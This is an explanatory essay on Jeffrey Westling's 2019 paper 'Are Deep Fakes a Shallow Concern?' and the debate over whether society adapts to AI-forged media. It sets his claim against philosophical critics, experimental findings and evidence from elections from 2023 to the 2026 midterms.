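# Jeffrey Westling's "Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?" and the claim that society adapts to forged media

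## The 2019 paper and the fear of deepfakes it answered

*Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* is a 2019 paper by Jeffrey Westling, then a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government. It is about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with artificial intelligence to pass for real records of a person or event. Many lawmakers, scholars and journalists feared at the time that deepfakes would either deceive the public or destroy its trust in recordings altogether. Westling expected neither, and predicted that people would learn to judge videos by signs outside the image, much as he thought they had done with photographs after Photoshop made those easy to alter. He concluded that the case for new regulation was much weaker than it seemed.

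### Deepfakes and the alarm about them, 2017 to 2019

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who made realistic fake pornographic videos of celebrities, as Westling recounted in *Deep Fakes: Let's Not Go Off the Deep End*, a January 2019 essay for the technology blog Techdirt. "Deep" is short for deep learning, a kind of machine learning. The program trains on many recordings of a person until it can reproduce their face or voice in scenes that never took place. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* (2019) dates the first widely known amateur face-swap videos to November 2017. Reddit banned the forum devoted to them after a public outcry, and the press went on to use the word for any video of this kind.

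Film studios had been able to fake such footage for decades. Blitz (2020), in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods*, gives the example of *Forrest Gump* (1994), in which President Lyndon Johnson hands a medal to a fictional character. Deep learning cut the time, money and skill required. Many deepfakes in 2019 still had flaws that an ordinary viewer could spot, but some uses were already serious. Feeney (2020), in *Defending the Indispensable*, describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used commercial voice software to impersonate the head of a German parent company. They got the chief executive of its British energy subsidiary to send them $243,000.

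The political fake that drew the most attention that year was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that spread on social media in May 2019. Someone had slowed down footage of an ordinary speech, without using deep learning, to make her seem to slur her words as if drunk. Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for media made misleading by simple means, such as changing the speed, cropping, or attaching a false caption. Westling thought that crude fakes like these could do most of what people feared from sophisticated ones.

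US officials were warning about deepfakes before one had swung an election. In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, and other intelligence chiefs told Congress that they expected foreign adversaries to try to use deepfakes, according to The Hill's *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of deepfakes*. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 13, the chairman, Adam Schiff, said that such videos "have the capacity to disrupt entire campaigns, including that for the presidency", as reported in Associated Press' *Lawmakers say doctored videos pose national security threat* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2019) similarly warned members of Congress that falsified videos of public figures could erode public trust, damage public discourse, or even sway an election. By then DARPA, the Pentagon's research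 agency, was running two programs to detect manipulated media.

Legislators were also writing bills. Senator Ben Sasse had proposed a federal prohibition on malicious deepfakes in 2018. Virginia outlawed distributing deepfake pornography made without the subject's consent. Texas made it an offense to create and distribute, within 30 days of an election, a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

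### Chesney and Citron's case

The fullest argument for alarm came from two law professors, Robert Chesney of the University of Texas and Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland. They sketched it in a February 2018 post on the legal site Lawfare and developed it in *Deep Fakes* (2019), a long article for the *California Law Review*. The article starts with a fake that needed no AI. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a doctored image circulated of Emma González, a survivor, tearing up the US Constitution, and many people believed it. Chesney and Citron list the harms as a distorted debate on gun control, probable anguish for González, and an insult to other Parkland victims. They reason that if a crude fake could do this much harm, realistic video that many more people could make would do more.

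In their best-known scenario, someone releases a deepfake the day before an election that appears to show a candidate making an inflammatory statement. Even a fake that experts could expose within a few days might influence the vote before voters heard the correction. Blitz, a law professor at Oklahoma City University who draws heavily on their article, lists other harms they considered: fraud, defamation, and fabricated footage of missile attacks or riots. They also wrote about sexual deepfakes, which they thought could do profound psychological damage to the person shown even when viewers knew from a disclaimer that the video was fake. These are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

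Chesney and Citron also worried about genuine recordings. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake, and some people will believe it. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend", a term that Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* credits to their article.

Blitz reports the professors' contrast between "truth decay", which happens when fakes succeed, and "trust decay", which happens when people respond by doubting all video. Educating the public is an awkward solution because teaching viewers to be suspicious protects them from fakes but also leads to trust decay, which makes it easier for liars to dismiss real video as fake.

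Westling and the two professors drew opposite lessons from the González image. In a footnote to his June 2019 statement to Congress, he cited a CNN report that people had liked or shared the fake about 5,000 times before anyone debunked it, while one tweet debunking it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares. He took this as evidence that a debunking can spread more widely than the forgery. The figures suggest that it did for one image in one week, but they don't show how many people went on believing the fake. A correction also does not undo what González went through.

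### What Westling claimed

In the abstract of *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* Westling challenges what he says is an unstated assumption among critics that, once deepfakes became advanced and easy to make, people would either believe them without question or grow so distrustful of video that they dismissed real footage too. He argues that the likely outcome "may lie somewhere in the middle", with society developing "proxy mechanisms" for judging whether a video is reliable. These rely on signs outside the image itself, such as who published the video, whether others confirm it, and whether it fits known facts.

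Westling bases this on two observations. First, our trust in images and video may come largely from social norms about how people use them, and less from anything inherent in the medium. Second, digital photo editing provoked similar fears in the 1990s, and in his view neither of the predicted outcomes occurred. He concludes that the need for a policy response is "strongly lessened" to the extent that ordinary social processes are likely to manage the effect of deepfakes on "perceptions of truth".

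Westling's wording is more careful than his title. He qualifies both his prediction and his observation about norms with "may", and he denies only that deepfakes will *necessarily* fool the public or lead it to reject the truth. Chesney and Citron could accept much of this modest claim, since they were describing risks. His policy conclusion is firmer. It requires the middle outcome to be both likely and good enough, which the modest claim doesn't establish. A society could keep its general trust in video while politicians still regularly benefit from the liar's dividend, because a politician who denies a real recording only has to persuade his own supporters.

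In the abstract, Westling also defines deepfakes narrowly, as AI-generated material "designed to appear as an authentic record of actual speech". This definition covers a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, but it fits poorly with the pornographic videos that gave the technology its name. The harm those videos do does not depend on anyone being deceived, so a thesis about perceptions of truth barely applies to them.

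The regulation he mainly had in mind was a change to Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Feeney traces the law to two court cases. In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookstore and found it not responsible for defamatory claims in a newsletter it carried. Four years later a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because it screened its message boards. Companies that moderated their services therefore faced more legal risk than those that didn't. Congress changed this in 1996 with Section 230, under which a platform does not count as the publisher of its users' posts and may remove material it finds objectionable without becoming liable. Exceptions include federal crimes, intellectual property claims and content associated with sex trafficking.

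Citron and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution proposed letting platforms keep the shield only if they took "reasonable steps" against unlawful uses of their services. Senator Mark Warner suggested withdrawing it for deepfakes that a judge had found to violate a person's dignity or reputation. Westling opposed such amendments.

### From blog essay to hearing record

Westling developed the argument publicly in stages over about fifteen months. In October 2018 he wrote a short opinion piece on deepfakes for Morning Consult. His January 2019 Techdirt essay contains the core of the later work, which can be called the adaptation claim. It holds that once people know what a forgery technology can do, habits and institutions change, and the technology's harms shrink without major legislation. His main example is Photoshop. He admits that, unlike in the 1990s, anyone with a smartphone could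 now make a fake and the internet would spread it much faster, but he does not think these differences change the conclusion.

His second Techdirt essay, *Deception & Trust*, followed at the end of February and deals with the psychology of belief. Westling argues that people decide what to believe mainly by what they already think and who shared the material, so realism matters less than critics supposed. In March the R Street Institute (2019) published a two-page briefing on the law by Westling and Charles Duan, the institute's director of technology and innovation policy. They advised against amending Section 230 and favored narrow measures aimed at the person who makes and shares a harmful fake rather than at the technology.

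In June, Westling sent a written statement to the House Intelligence Committee for the hearing at which Schiff gave his warning and Citron testified. In *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, Westling (2019) told the committee that society would adapt on its own, but asked, "How quickly will this process happen?" He wrote that people would be harmed in the meantime, so Congress should try to speed up the process, chiefly by educating the public. As a model, he cited a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to deliver a public service announcement, until viewers learn that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. He did not address in the statement whether such lessons might also help liars.

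A version of the full paper existed by then, since the copy in House files is dated June 2019. Westling posted it on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, on July 24. He presented it at TPRC47, a communications policy research conference in Washington, on September 21 and last revised it on October 11.

On January 8, 2020, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its own hearing on online deception, and Westling (2020) wrote to its leaders to offer them the paper. In the letter he restated the adaptation claim but conceded that harms will occur and that Congress "may indeed have a role to play in limiting their impact". The chairwoman, Jan Schakowsky, submitted both the letter and the paper for the record, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing transcript. Members of Congress routinely do this with material they disagree with, and she plainly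 did disagree. In her opening remarks, released by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2020), she blamed Congress's "laissez faire approach" for letting deceptive practices flourish online. She also called Facebook's new deepfake policy wholly inadequate because it would have done nothing about the Pelosi video.

Westling did not testify. The Benton Institute's *Americans at Risk* (2020) lists the witnesses as Monika Bickert of Facebook, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the law professor Justin Hurwitz, and Joan Donovan, who co-wrote the report on cheap fakes.

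### Reception

Support for the paper came mostly from people who already shared its politics. *From The Upload*, a column on the R Street Institute think tank's own site, sided with Westling against "the assumption that culture is static". It added a separate reason for calm, arguing that deepfakes work best when they are few and well targeted, and that cheap digital connection makes that unlikely. A June 2020 press article, which the R Street Institute excerpted as *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver*, quoted Westling on why Photoshop never became the "death of trust".

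Feeney, who ran the Cato Institute's project on emerging technologies, made the most substantial use of the paper, in a working paper defending Section 230. He cites Westling twice, once for examples of how society was already responding to fakes and once for the Photoshop history. Feeney also explains the disagreement more clearly than Westling does. He writes that the right amount of skepticism in a society is somewhere between none and total, and the fear is that deepfakes will push people toward one extreme or the other. But he accepts the history without testing it, and Cato, like R Street, generally opposes regulation of this kind.

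Few scholars engaged with the paper. Blitz, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, considers the same idea, that people may adjust to deepfakes as they did to Photoshop, but he cites nobody for it and is much less confident than Westling. He points out that viewers of a film with special effects know from the setting that they are watching fiction, while a clip on social media or in a text message from a friend may give no such sign. He thinks nobody can say how destabilizing deepfakes will be without evidence on how viewers respond to them.

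## Why people believe a video

Westling's prediction depends on why people believe recordings. *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* suggests that social norms are the main reason. On this view, a news photograph is credible more because newspapers fire photographers who alter their pictures than because of how cameras work. In a 2020 remark that the R Street Institute republished, Westling said that society "has never relied solely on the content itself". If that is right, a technology that can fake any footage need not destroy trust, because the norms can survive it or people can make new ones.

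His psychological claim, that the realism of a fake matters less than critics supposed, needs different evidence.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) gives a reason to think that norms cannot easily replace what recordings do. Most of what we know about public events comes from other people's word. We can rely on it partly because people who lie or get things wrong risk their reputations, and recordings raise that risk. Sometimes recordings correct the record directly. Richard Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks the indirect effect is more important. People who describe a public event know that someone may have filmed it, which gives even a dishonest person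 a reason to be accurate. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", meaning a check on ordinary testimony.

Rini's main fear is that people will stop believing real recordings. She imagines a tape from late in an election campaign in which Donald Trump seems to collude with Russian agents. Trump calls the tape a fake. Rini does not admire Trump, but she writes that she would seriously doubt the tape because many people would have a motive to forge it. Something similar has since happened with photographs. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), a law review article, recounts that Trump falsely claimed in 2024 that pictures of Kamala Harris's huge rally crowds were fake.

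Rini argues that after enough of these disputes, people would judge a recording, like a painting, only by the reputation of whoever made it. Westling predicts a similar future, in which people judge a video by proxy signals, and he regards it as a successful adaptation. Rini thinks society would lose the one thing that could check everybody's reputation. She notes that smartphone footage of police brutality has helped Black Americans confront a public that did not believe them. Proxy signals favor people and institutions that already have good reputations, so a bystander with a phone stands to lose more from the change than a television network.

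Rini anticipates the objection that Photoshop did no such damage, and gives reasons why video may be different. Video with sound is more gripping than still images. Machine learning may also let people produce false footage on demand. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had recorded such an incident. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody believed that such footage could be faked overnight. Automation would also let propagandists flood the public with conflicting videos until people gave up trying to work out which were real.

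Her last reason bears most directly on Westling's historical argument. She argues that people could safely distrust photographs because they could ask to see the video. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she was not sure there was another ledge after this one. If she is right, society's adjustment to Photoshop depended on trustworthy video, which deepfakes take away.

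### The case that norms were doing the work all along

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, answers that recordings never had the independence Rini credits them with. Drawing on work about instruments, he argues that someone who reads a thermometer depends on a whole practice of designing, making and maintaining thermometers properly, even though they don't trust any particular person. Photographs and videos likewise depend on people who shoot, edit and publish them by certain rules. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks we still trust photography in fields such as news because manipulation there "is unprofessional, and is punished".

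Habgood-Coote gives a philosophical argument for Westling's premise about norms. He concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable, as misleading edits and false captions already do, but don't change what kind of evidence it is. He also doubts that testimony needs a single backstop, since we may be able to check different people's accounts against one another.

Habgood-Coote's evidence that norms can have this effect comes from the American press. In the 1880s newspapers routinely retouched their photographs, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". Following the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote describes how reporters, and then press photographers, built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. This took decades, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing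 composite pictures of news events in the 1920s. The insult worked on people who had jobs and reputations to lose. Someone posting anonymously risks neither, so the precedent supports Westling's claim more strongly for newsrooms than for social media.

Habgood-Coote is much less confident than Westling that society will adapt. He thinks the norms of image-making have often served some people badly. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers calibrated film for white skin, so even unaltered photographs misrepresented darker faces. He expects the most serious harms of deepfakes to fall on women and minorities, through pornography and racist propaganda that can do harm without fooling anyone. He also considers much of the public's distrust of the media justified, which poses a problem for a theory in which news organizations supply many of the proxy signals. Westling's main remedy is education,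 while Habgood-Coote suggests removing the profit from deepfake pornography, banning forums for it on mainstream sites, and taking down open-source tools.

### How much information a video carries

Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree about whether deepfakes change the kind of evidence a video provides. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, *Deepfakes*, explains this measure of information, which Fallis takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not, and it carries more as the difference grows. For example, the stripes of a venomous coral snake are a good warning until harmless king snakes with similar stripes become common. An observer can then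 infer less from the stripes, even though the coral snake has not changed.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 rumors about politicians are going around and 100 are true, so the prior chance that any one rumor is true is 10%. A real video appears for 90% of the true rumors. Once a viewer has seen a video of a rumor, the chance that the rumor is true is the number of real videos divided by the number of all videos.

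| Situation | Real videos | Fake videos | Chance that the rumor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes appear for 1% of false rumors | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Fakes appear for 30% of false rumors | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| The same, but a publisher stops 95% of fakes | 90 | 13.5 | 87% |
| The same, but a publisher stops 50% of fakes | 90 | 135 | 40% |

When fakes become common, a video goes from near-proof to weak evidence. Viewers can recover most of that loss, without getting better at spotting fakes themselves, if they get their videos from a publisher that passes every real one and stops 95% of the fakes. Proxy signals play this role in Westling's theory. But the recovery depends on the publisher's competence, as the last row shows, and on the viewer's trust. A viewer who suspects the publisher of letting through any fake that suits its politics is back near 25%, however careful the publisher really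 is.

By the same arithmetic, prior beliefs matter more as fakes multiply. A second viewer, who dislikes the politician, puts the chance at 50% before seeing the video. When fakes are rare, the video raises this viewer's estimate to 99% and the first viewer's to 91%, so they nearly agree. When fakes are common, the second viewer ends up at 75% and the first at only 25%. Rini predicts this kind of partisan split over contested recordings, and it can happen even if both viewers reason correctly.

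Much therefore depends on whether a figure near 30% is realistic. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely, but uses a richer theory of animal signaling to argue that the threat might still be negligible.

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, gives practical reasons to doubt that political fakes will reach their intended audience. A faker needs more than software. He must also know which voters are undecided and what worries them, pick the right moment, and place the video in media those voters use. Few internet trolls or party activists can do all that. Committed partisans are also hard to reach, because they choose news sources that favor their own side. Sorell limits the argument to party politics in Western democracies and grants that someone settling a personal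 score has a much easier task, since the victim's friends are few and easy to find.

### Westling's psychological case

In *Deception & Trust*, Westling starts with the person who shared the item, since people online tend to treat that person as its source. He relies on a 2017 American Press Institute study in which participants were more likely to trust an article if someone they trusted had shared it. He argues that humans evolved to believe their own circle, with little regard for the quality of the information, because groups whose members could rely on one another did better.

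Existing beliefs also affect whether people believe a video. People who meet evidence against their views feel a tension, called cognitive dissonance, and often relieve it by dismissing the evidence. The resulting preference for evidence that fits their views is called confirmation bias. Westling's example is a photograph of the crowd at Trump's inauguration in 2017. Many Trump supporters said it showed a fuller crowd than it did, despite video and a side-by-side comparison, because they knew whose inauguration it was. Westling admits that some of them may have been knowingly lying, which weakens the episode as evidence about belief.

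In his statement to the House Intelligence Committee, Westling added that words alone can plant a false memory. He cited a 1997 article by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus on a study in which almost 30% of subjects came to remember, partly or fully, an event that researchers had only described to them. He also pointed out that some of the most viral items online are single images, which convey an idea faster than a video, and that people tend to share what they see others sharing.

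These examples show that a fake can succeed without being realistic, but realism may still help. About 70% of the subjects in the memory study did not acquire the false memory, and a realistic video might have worked on more of them. The inauguration photograph did not persuade committed supporters, but people with no stake may well have believed what it showed. Westling himself wrote in 2019 that many people still took video as "an undeniable record of events".

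Sorell makes a better argument for the same conclusion. The actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez secretly recorded the film producer Harvey Weinstein apparently admitting that he had touched her breast. The poor sound and lack of picture make the recording more convincing, because listeners expect them from a hidden microphone. A forger could imitate those flaws, while a polished fake of the same scene might look staged. A recording's credibility depends on whether it fits the circumstances in which someone supposedly made it.

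The psychological case also weakens the adaptation claim. Trust in whoever shared an item is a proxy signal, and by Westling's account people follow it whether or not the sharer knows anything. People also judge whether a video fits known facts by what they already believe the facts to be. The habits that are supposed to protect viewers from deepfakes are therefore much the same ones that lead them to believe false stories now. Westling came close to admitting this when he told the committee that education could reduce the impact of a fake "to the extent that people desire the truth".

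An episode Westling described on Techdirt in April 2020 shows how unreliable these signals can be. News that the mathematician John Conway had died first appeared in a tweet from a fellow mathematician. Most users believed it at once, which Westling attributed to the writer's standing in the same community. Then some noticed that the tweet gave no source, and many people deleted their condolences while others fought over Conway's Wikipedia page. The signals worked in the end, when people who knew Conway cleared up the confusion, but for a while they led people to doubt a true report.

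### What the experiments show

The most direct way to test whether realism matters is to present the same falsehood in different formats, as Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger did in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They presented a representative sample of Americans with made-up political scandals as deepfake video, audio or text. The videos convinced nearly half of the people who saw them, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing. This is good evidence for Westling's view that deepfakes have no special power to deceive, but it also shows how easily people believe a false scandal in any format.

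An earlier British experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick found much less deception. They showed 2,005 people one of three cuts of BuzzFeed's Obama deepfake, according to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. Sorell reports that 14.9% of those who saw a four-second clip, in which Obama seems to insult Trump, said that Obama had really used those words. The figure was 16.4% for a 26-second clip and 16.9% for the full video, which reveals that the footage is fake.

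The short clips did leave more people unsure, with over a third of their viewers answering "don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. This fits Rini's and Fallis's worry about doubt better than the fear of mass deception. But every group saw some version of the fake, so we can't tell from these figures how many people would have answered yes without seeing it. Obama was also unlikely to say such a thing in public, and a more plausible fake might have fooled more people.

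Other research suggests that the images themselves do little to help viewers spot a fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experimental evidence, cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos. They also overestimated their ability to do so, and people who are sure they can spot a fake have little reason to look for proxy signals.

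Westling told Congress in 2019 that the mistakes in many deepfakes would be "easily noticeable" and would help teach the public about the technology. That was still partly true in 2022, when a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender. Habgood-Coote points out that the head sat off-center and the face and neck were different colors. By 2026, *Deepest Fakes* described deepfakes as seamless combinations of faces and voices. Viewers now have to rely almost entirely on evidence outside the image, as Westling expected, but they no longer see the errors he thought would prepare them to do so.

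Warnings are one such sign, and the British experiment gives some idea of their effect. Of the people who saw the full video, 55.6% correctly said that Obama had not spoken the words, compared with 46.7% of those who saw the 26-second clip. The explanation in the full video seems to have helped people who would otherwise have been unsure, but it did not reduce the share who believed that the insult was real.

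Political fakes, like the sexual ones that Chesney and Citron wrote about, can do harm even when nobody believes them. Rini describes a Reddit user who, in January 2018, requested a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. The user expected everyone to know the video was fake but thought it would ruin Kadyrov's reputation anyway. Westling allowed for something similar in *Deception & Trust*, writing that false content can strengthen people's existing beliefs even if they know it is an exaggeration or a parody. Teaching people to recognize deepfakes would do little to prevent that effect.

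## The Photoshop comparison and what happened after generative AI spread

If people judge a video mostly by who shared it and what they already believe, anyone who claims that society adapts to forged media has to explain how those habits improve. Westling bases his explanation on the history of photo editing.

### Westling's history of Photoshop

Adobe released the first commercial version of Photoshop in 1990. Westling recounts in his first Techdirt essay that rival programs took some expertise, but anyone with a Macintosh could use Photoshop. That July, Newsweek published "When Photographs Lie". The article said that China's leaders had tried to stop photographers from exposing their lies about the 1989 Beijing massacre, and predicted that in the future such leaders "wouldn't even worry about photographers".

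Westling thinks the public learned what Photoshop could do mainly from its misuse. Many early manipulations were clumsy, with an extra hand or a misplaced object, and people made fun of them. In June 1994 Time put O.J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover and darkened his skin. Newsweek ran the unaltered picture, so shoppers saw the two side by side in supermarkets, and many of them learned about photo editing from the outcry. Fashion magazines had retouched their cover models for years. Health organizations began to warn that the pictures encouraged eating disorders, and in 2006 the soap brand Dove released a video showing a model before and after retouching.

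Westling told Congress in 2019 that many publishers adopted codes of ethics to reassure their readers, and that photographers learned an altered picture could get them fired. His example is a Los Angeles Times photographer who in 2003 made a more powerful picture by combining two photographs of British soldiers directing Iraqi civilians. The newspaper fired him, printed both originals and explained to readers what had happened. By Westling's account, readers learned to consider where a picture came from, and society adapted without major legislation.

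Westling expects video to follow the same course. BuzzFeed made its Obama deepfake to show viewers what the technology could do, and the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi did so unintentionally. People shared the Pelosi clip millions of times on Facebook, and President Trump tweeted a similar video. But The Washington Post worked out how the clip was made, and the cable networks covered the story at length. Westling considers this progress because millions of people learned that a video can misrepresent what happened.

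### How far video resembles photography

The last step in this history, that readers changed how they judge photographs, is the weakest. Westling shows that scandals broke out and that publishers changed their rules, but in the essay and the statement he offers no survey or experiment to support that step. Simon and Altay (2025) make the same claim about Photoshop in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections. They write that society "largely seems to have retained trust in depictions of reality", but they don't measure this either.

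Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of The New York Times Magazine, thinks trust in photographs did erode. Westling quotes him and concedes that nobody can still say the camera never lies, but denies that a crisis of truth followed. Ritchin says people used to trust a photograph more because of how cameras work than because of who took it, and that they no longer can. Westling describes the same change but calls it adaptation, so the two disagree less than it seems.

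The fashion pictures fit the argument least well. People have known for decades that magazines retouch their models, but knowing this doesn't necessarily prevent the harm Westling describes, an unrealistic idea of beauty. In a footnote to his statement, he admits that altered images are still an issue on Instagram and mentions a Reddit forum about them with more than 400,000 subscribers.

These fakes were also easier to expose because someone had the original. Newsweek had the real police photograph, and reporters could find the real Pelosi speech. Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Deep Fakes* points out that if Pelosi had been less famous, an unedited recording might have been harder to find and the fake harder to check. A fully generated video has no original to compare it with. Deepfakes have also lost most of the visible errors that Westling expected to teach the public. People can still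 learn from a good fake once somebody exposes it, but they will learn mostly from fakes of famous people, because reporters have most reason to check those.

Westling concedes that deepfakes are easier to make than edited photographs were and spread faster. He also told Congress that the work of broadcasters and cable networks might become "less effective as fewer people rely on traditional sources of news". He answers that journalists and independent fact-checkers still have a strong incentive to debunk fakes. That gives them a reason to publish corrections, but it doesn't explain why the people who saw a fake would see them.

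Simon and Altay are more reassuring, noting that people in international surveys still often turn to mainstream outlets, even though they don't trust them much, and that successful online presenters also have reputations to protect. Their example is HugoDécrypte, France's largest news influencer, who has become a respected source of mainstream coverage. The trend in the United States fits Westling's argument less well. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 54% of Americans said they got news from social media and video networks each week, compared with 50% from television.

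Westling and the team of Chesney and Citron drew opposite lessons from the doctored photograph of Emma González. The case shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction worked. Westling counted likes and shares of the fake only until the debunking began, but he set no such cutoff for the tweet that debunked it. Many of the people who shared the correction may also have been González's supporters, who never believed the fake.

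### What awareness does to true videos

If people mostly accept what suits them, as Westling argues, then learning that anyone can fake a video gives them a new excuse to reject a real one. Barari and colleagues also asked the subjects of their deepfake experiment to tell real videos from fake ones. They often mistook a real video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Informing them about deepfakes, or prompting them to think about accuracy, helped only sometimes, and then only a little.

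People without a partisan motive can make the same mistake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake video of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

People can be fooled less often without getting better at telling real videos from fakes. Suppose viewers see 100 real videos and 100 fakes, and believe 90 of the real ones and 50 of the fakes. A public campaign about deepfakes then makes them more suspicious of all videos, and they believe only 70 of the real ones and 30 of the fakes. They are fooled by 20 fewer fakes, but they also reject 20 more real videos, so the difference between the number of real and fake videos they believe is still 40. Proxy signals would have to widen that difference,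 or at least keep it from shrinking as fakes improve.

Some evidence suggests that people are already too suspicious. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but tended to doubt true news too much. This is good evidence that the public is less gullible than feared. It also suggests that Westling's favored remedy, education about what fakers can do, could worsen the more common error of doubting true news unless it also teaches people when to believe.

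Westling doesn't say what result would count against his prediction. He asks how quickly society will adapt, but sets no deadline and proposes no measure. In the history he recounts, thirteen years passed between Photoshop's release and the firing at the Los Angeles Times. By late 2026, only nine had passed since the first widely known face-swap videos. A defender can therefore answer any bad news by saying that society is still adjusting. *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* also places the likely outcome "somewhere in the middle" between complete belief and complete distrust, so almost any result short of a collapse would fit the prediction.

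A fairer test of the adaptation claim would be whether people can still tell real videos from fakes as generators improve, and whether politicians who falsely call a real recording fake face consequences. The claim would be wrong if people kept getting worse at telling the two apart, or if such denials kept working long after everyone had heard of deepfakes.

### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, as generative AI was becoming widely available. Simon and Altay conclude that the disaster many had predicted did not happen. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. The other counts they collected were also low.

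| Place | Material examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers examined on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |

These percentages come from different kinds of material, so they can't be compared closely, and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they notice. Still, cheap fakes and other old methods were clearly far more common. In the US race, *Deepest Fakes* mentions robocalls, a picture of Biden in military fatigues and one of Black voters embracing Trump. Fact-checkers debunked the pictures, and the consultant behind the robocalls faced criminal charges and a large fine.

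A case in Slovakia came closest to Chesney and Citron's scenario of a fake on the eve of an election. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a faked recording spread widely online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be involved in rigging the vote. His pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay say the clip's effect is unclear. They think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the clip's spread and the opponent's win.

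The record supports Westling's forecast better than it supports his explanation. Simon and Altay argue that changing voters' minds is hard in any medium. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects. Voters had few deepfakes to learn from, and if the fakes of 2024 did little because persuasion is hard, voters did not need to have learned anything about them.

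Simon and Altay want much better data before anyone draws firm conclusions. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads that campaigns made or enhanced with AI. By early September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The count was 220 in October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Total spending reached $187 million, over 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*,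 2026).

These sums measure what campaigns paid to promote the ads, not how many voters the ads deceived. The Wesleyan count includes any ad with AI-made visuals, not just deepfakes of candidates. Even $187 million is only about 1% of the more than $15 billion that campaigns and their allies spent in the 2024 cycle.

More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share may be higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of their ads by searching for AI disclaimers and may have missed more of those without one. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws.

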